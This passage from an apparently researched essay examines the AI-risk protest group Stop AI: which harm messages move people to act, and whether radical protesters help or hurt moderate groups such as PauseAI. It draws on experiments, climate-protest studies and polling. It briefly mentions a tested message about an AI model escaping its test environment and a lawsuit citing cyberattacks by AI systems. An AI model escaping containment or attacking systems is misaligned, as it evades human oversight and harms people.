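A later proposal, since deleted, called for a permanent ban on neural networks, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, "on any computer above 10^25 FLOPS", with life in prison for violators. If the figure meant the total computation used in training, the limit was a hundred times higher than the old danger line, and Weiss-Blatt notes that tens of existing models had already crossed it. But FLOPS with a capital S usually means calculations per second, and no computer comes anywhere near 10^25 of those, so the ban, read literally, would have stopped nothing. Given the penalty, the group needed to be clear about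 what the figure measured.

### Which harms move people to act?

A better-written warning might not have helped much, because messages about extinction do badly in tests of what gets people to act. The most relevant test comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. In a trial published in March 2026, it had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then measured their willingness to do something about them. The trial tested eleven harms. The researchers assigned the readings at random and pre-registered their plan before seeing the results.

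Extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores on the Lab's 100-point index:

| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The trial measured what people did as well as what they said they would do, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger predicted whether people would act, but anxiety did not. Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did, perhaps because a weapon helps them picture how AI could kill.

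An index score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act, and scores ranging from 14 to 100 can make a modest difference look enormous. If the Lab divided its sample evenly, only about 300 people read about each harm, so the order in the middle of the table may be unreliable. The participants were all British, whereas Stop AI recruits in California. The Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, acknowledged that messages which work in an experiment may fail in real campaigns.

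The trial is also a poor match for what Stop AI was trying to do, because it measured what moves ordinary people to take fairly easy steps. A blockade needs only a handful of people who are willing to go to jail, and warning of extinction may be a good way to find them. Weiss-Blatt's headline on the Lab's study, listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, was that the public "Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", yet she also thinks those warnings radicalise people. Both views could be right if the warnings have little effect on most people but a strong effect on a few.

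Other tests had similar results to the Lab's. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst, while those about jobs and children did best. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on American focus groups who reacted to messages moment by moment. The story that worked for both conservatives and liberals began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then turned to catastrophe. It seems that a message can include extinction but works better if it doesn't open with it.

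The extinction-risk message may work better on politicians. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI, a campaign group, with using it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. Legislators at a briefing have more time to hear the argument than people walking past a blockade.

A group that chooses whichever message tests best risks being accused of propaganda. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that organisations are surveying the public for anything that will turn it against AI. Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. Kirchner's message may have had other faults, but Ng's criticism of survey-tested messages would not apply to it.

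### The message under Hall

Hall had begun to move away from that message before any of the 2026 results came out. After his election on 28 October 2025, he wanted to stress that a better future was still possible "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary". Kaufmyn's interview from jail in August 2026 covered much more than extinction, which suggests that the broader approach continued after the upheaval of November 2025.

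Broadening the message looks wise on the evidence above, but the case for making it more hopeful is less clear. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, hopeful messages raised support for regulating AI the most, but fearful ones had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which is closer to a pause than to ordinary regulation, so fearful messages may help it more than they help most campaigns. *UK Compass*, a 2026 study of British opinion that tested policy messages, also found that hopeful ones lost their appeal on reflection when they included no plan and named nobody to carry it out.

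Hall did have a rough plan, which was to help organise a global general strike before AI takes so many jobs that workers can no longer exert pressure by striking. This fits Sharp's theory much better than blocking a door, because companies and governments depend on workers. But it would need many millions of them, far more than Stop AI has come close to organising.

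## Do radical protesters help or hurt the wider campaign on AI risk?

Stop AI could change how people see everyone else who warns about AI, even if it never organises a strike or closes an office for good. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most radical members raise or lower support for its moderate members or its goals. The term comes from Herbert Haines, who studied the funding of American civil rights groups in the 1960s. According to Social Change Lab, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations when more radical ones were active.

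### How the effect works

Radical protesters can increase support for moderate groups through what psychologists call a contrast effect. A lawful rally looks mild to someone who has read that another group chained a company's doors, so that person may identify more easily with the people at the rally and become more willing to support them. Radicals can also help by drawing attention to the issue. A blockade gets AI into the news, and reporters and politicians then look for somebody respectable to talk to about it.

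Radical protesters hurt the wider campaign when people do not distinguish them from moderate campaigners. People then assume that everyone worried about AI is like the protesters who chain doors shut, and they trust those who attend rallies less.

Stop AI is radical in both its tactics and its demands, since it breaks the law and wants a permanent ban, while PauseAI obeys the law and wants a pause.

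Researchers cannot separate cause from effect using history alone. If a moderate group does well while radicals are active, the radicals may have helped it, or the radicals may have adopted their tactics because the moderates were already getting all the attention. Researchers have therefore run experiments.

### Three main studies

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people in total, that tested tactics and demands separately. In the larger experiment, 1,656 people read about an invented climate group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, others that its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The researchers also varied the group's demand, from phasing out fossil fuels over 15 years to ending their use within one year.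 Everyone then read the same description of a moderate climate group.

Average support for the moderates was 73.15 on a 100-point scale when the other group used radical tactics and 69.31 when it was peaceful, a small gain of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The other group's demand made no significant difference. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI, but Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would do little to make a pause look moderate.

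Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design favoured a positive result because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. With more time in between, participants might have confused the two. The researchers also warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the groups were really the same. Participants did not learn that the radicals' founders had come from the moderate group, as a reader of Stop AI's history would.

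In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas licences, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. A UN climate summit was under way at the same time, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the protests caused it. The link between individual changes is better evidence, because support for Friends of the Earth tended to grow most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most.

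The effect was tiny, however. In the figures Social Change Lab published from this survey, each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 of a point more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by 0.21 of a point. Multiplying the two gives an increase in support of about 0.02 of a point, roughly a third of the total rise in average support. Even this estimate assumes that awareness caused the support, but someone who followed more climate news that fortnight might have both heard more about Just Stop Oil and come to like Friends of the Earth.

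Radical protesters usually lose support themselves. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that movements lost support when their actions seemed harmful to others or highly disruptive. Participants also became less supportive of the movement's central cause, largely regardless of their earlier views. Yet the same actions can put useful pressure on institutions, which creates the dilemma. A closely related paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic alongside blocking traffic, so Stop AI's talk of murderers may also reduce its support.

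Willer and Feinberg worked on both the 2020 and the 2022 papers. Most of the results are compatible, because a radical group can become less popular while a separate moderate group gains support. The results are less consistent on support for the cause itself, which fell in the 2020 paper but not in the 2022 paper.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no sign that extreme protests benefited a moderate group. In the experiment, 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists and the less willing they were to join the climate movement. This experiment deserves a lot of weight because it had almost three times as many participants as the American ones and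 because occupying an office is close to what Stop AI does.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results on the effects of violent radicals. In a British experiment with 485 people, a peaceful campus group gained support when a violent one campaigned alongside it. In an American experiment with 455 people, the main change was a drop in support for the violent group. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the moderates. That sample was just large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

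A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals can help or harm moderates, according to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*. Harm seemed more likely when radicals used violence. Unpopular radicals could still help if people could understand their concerns and did not think they had crossed a moral line.

Where people draw that line may depend on whom the protest disrupts. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German coverage of climate protest, suggested to Climate Matters that road blockades may have offended Germans much as violence offends people elsewhere, because cars matter so much in Germany. Social Change Lab had found no sign of harm to climate policy after an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign against oil depots, and speculated that this was because the campaign disrupted the public less. Stop AI has mostly obstructed the company it objects to, which should annoy fewer people than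 blocking traffic.

### Do disruptive protests damage the cause?

Radical protest might bring moderate groups more members but turn the public against the policies they want, and that loss would outweigh the gain. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports experiments by Nylund and colleagues with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Joly also ran a survey experiment on obstruction by climate activists.

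| Study | Disruptive tactics | Support for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Actions that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive | Fell |
| Simpson and colleagues | Property damage, blockades and violence | No change found |
| Ostarek and colleagues | A week of motorway blockades | No clear link |
| French experiment | Occupying an office, blocking transport, damaging infrastructure | Fell |
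| Nylund and colleagues | Blockading and spray-painting property | No evidence of a fall |
| Joly | Mass obstruction | No significant change |

Most of these studies found no damage to the cause, but the largest one did. The difference may partly come from what each study measured and compared. The French researchers asked about specific policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and compared disruptive protest with a control condition. Simpson and colleagues compared disruptive protest with peaceful protest.

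When asked directly, people report more harm than most of the experiments find. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive but non-violent action lowered their support for efforts on climate change, 40% said it had no effect, and 13% said it raised their support. But people are not very good at judging what changed their minds, and some were probably just expressing dislike of the protesters.

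### What does publicity buy?

Cathy Rogers, a co-author of the Just Stop Oil survey who works with Social Change Lab, thinks radicals could either help or hurt the wider campaign on AI risk. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she said they can make a topic more prominent so that "all boats rise", but that violence can make the whole movement seem tarnished.

Rogers cites Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, as a hopeful example. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself said they had not achieved its goals. But mentions of "insulation" in British newspapers doubled in the following months, according to Energy Monitor, and Transformer reported that more moderate groups then gained traction and won policy changes. This suggests the blockades may have helped, but energy bills were also rising that winter,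 which would have made insulation more newsworthy anyway.

Just Stop Oil shows that much of the attention a protest group gets can go to things other than its demand. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that British newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after coverage of the group surged. By then the main political parties were also fighting over licences. Yet only about 14% of articles about Just Stop Oil mentioned them. In a small survey that July, 83% of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

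The Guardian, a newspaper fairly sympathetic to climate protest, clearly stated the climate protesters' demand in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022, but in only 2 of 34 in June 2023. Coverage of Stop AI also shifted away from the group's demands after Kirchner disappeared.

Berglund and colleagues judged Just Stop Oil "neither effective nor counterproductive" in its effect on public opinion. But Grant Shapps, then the energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", and the Conservative government used the group to justify new licences and tougher protest laws. Simpson and colleagues warned about this tactic, in which an opponent ties a mainstream organisation to an unpopular fringe.

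### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects radicals to hurt AI safety groups. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he accepts that radicals can benefit moderates, but only if people see the moderates as clearly distinct and cannot link them to the radicals. He thinks this separation is very unlikely for movements that AI safety organisations deliberately build.

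Few people know the argument for AI safety in any detail, so a noisy protest may be the first they hear of it, and will shape what they think the whole field is like. The field also has determined opponents, who will use every blunder against it. If the protesters and the policy experts share funders, opponents can easily link the two.

Leicht also thinks campaigners could undermine an advantage they already have, which is that public opposition looks genuine. He says this is partly why 99 US senators voted in 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. If activists had been organising that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured.

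The part about funders does not fit Stop AI well, because the group has feuded with the AI safety establishment. The argument about ignorance fits much better, because people who know nothing about AI safety will not know about these feuds.

### Can people tell Stop AI and PauseAI apart?

PauseAI broke with Stop AI's founders over illegal protest and has done most of what a moderate group can do to distance itself from Stop AI. Both groups condemned violence after the OpenAI lockdown in November 2025. Their protests also look different to passers-by.

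But Pause AI and Stop AI have a shared past and similar names, and both warn of extinction. Fortune's headline about the attack on Altman's home began "Pause AI and Stop AI". Techdirt's headline about Kirchner presented his case as a warning about "doomer rhetoric" in general. Even Transformer, which covers AI policy closely, opened with the threat to OpenAI in its article on whether AI safety should become a mass movement.

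Leicht's condition therefore probably holds for people who follow AI policy but not for people who see only a headline. Congressional staff can quickly learn that PauseAI expelled these men, but a voter who vaguely remembers that some anti-AI group frightened OpenAI's employees has no reason to look it up.

The effect also depends on who counts as a moderate. Leicht puts PauseAI among the protesters who might embarrass policy experts. Stop AI could make PauseAI look sensible by comparison while making work harder for a think tank that has never protested. According to Leicht, PauseAI's campaigns were becoming more popular in September 2025, when Stop AI had been blocking doors for a year. That is weak evidence that the blockades weren't badly hurting PauseAI, but it dates from before the lockdown.

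### Would a poll notice?

Any effect of Stop AI on national opinion is probably too small to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of American adults have heard of the group, and that hearing about it changes support for AI regulation among them by 4 percentage points, up or down. National support would then change by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points.

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. To detect a change of 0.2 points reliably, pollsters would need to question almost a million people before and another million after. Looking only at people who had heard of Stop AI wouldn't solve the problem, because a poll of 1,000 would include about 50 of them, with a margin of error of around 14 points.

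Ostarek and colleagues could study Just Stop Oil because 92% of their respondents had heard of it by the end of the campaign. At that level of awareness, the same 4-point change among people who have heard of a group would move national opinion by 3.7 points.

So flat national polls on AI cannot show that Stop AI was harmless. Any noticeable effect is more likely to be among the few people who have heard of the group, such as journalists, AI company staff and officials who write AI policy.

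### Traces in policy and later protests

The clearest official responses to Stop AI, such as the police warning about Kirchner and the prosecution of Kaufmyn, have concerned public order. They show that officials noticed the group, but not that it changed anyone's mind about AI. A bill or hearing that cited the group's arguments would be much better evidence of that.

The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI organisation, organised the August 2026 occupation of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington lobbying office, according to Wilkins. It was one of many actions planned that month in more than 20 states under the slogan "Dump Big Tech". A student organiser spoke about jobs, clean drinking water and the industry's money in elections. Stop AI might have inspired the occupation, but American environmentalists have used civil disobedience since the 1970s, as Dasch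 and colleagues note, so a climate group had no need to learn the tactic from Stop AI.

Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind in the same month as Reichstadter's hunger strike, is a likelier case. Yet Trazzi told Transformer that Gandhi inspired the fast, and described being frustrated by a small, brief PauseAI protest. It seems that moderate groups can produce radicals by being too mild for some supporters, as PauseAI had already done with Stop AI's founders.

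In November 2026 four nonprofits, not including Stop AI, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

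In the lawsuit, better-established organisations use lawful means to seek something close to what Stop AI wants. Simpson and colleagues' results give little reason to think that a radical demand makes other demands look moderate, so they do not support crediting the blockades with making the lawsuit's request respectable. The plaintiffs also had more obvious reasons to sue. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that their technology could one day destroy humanity.
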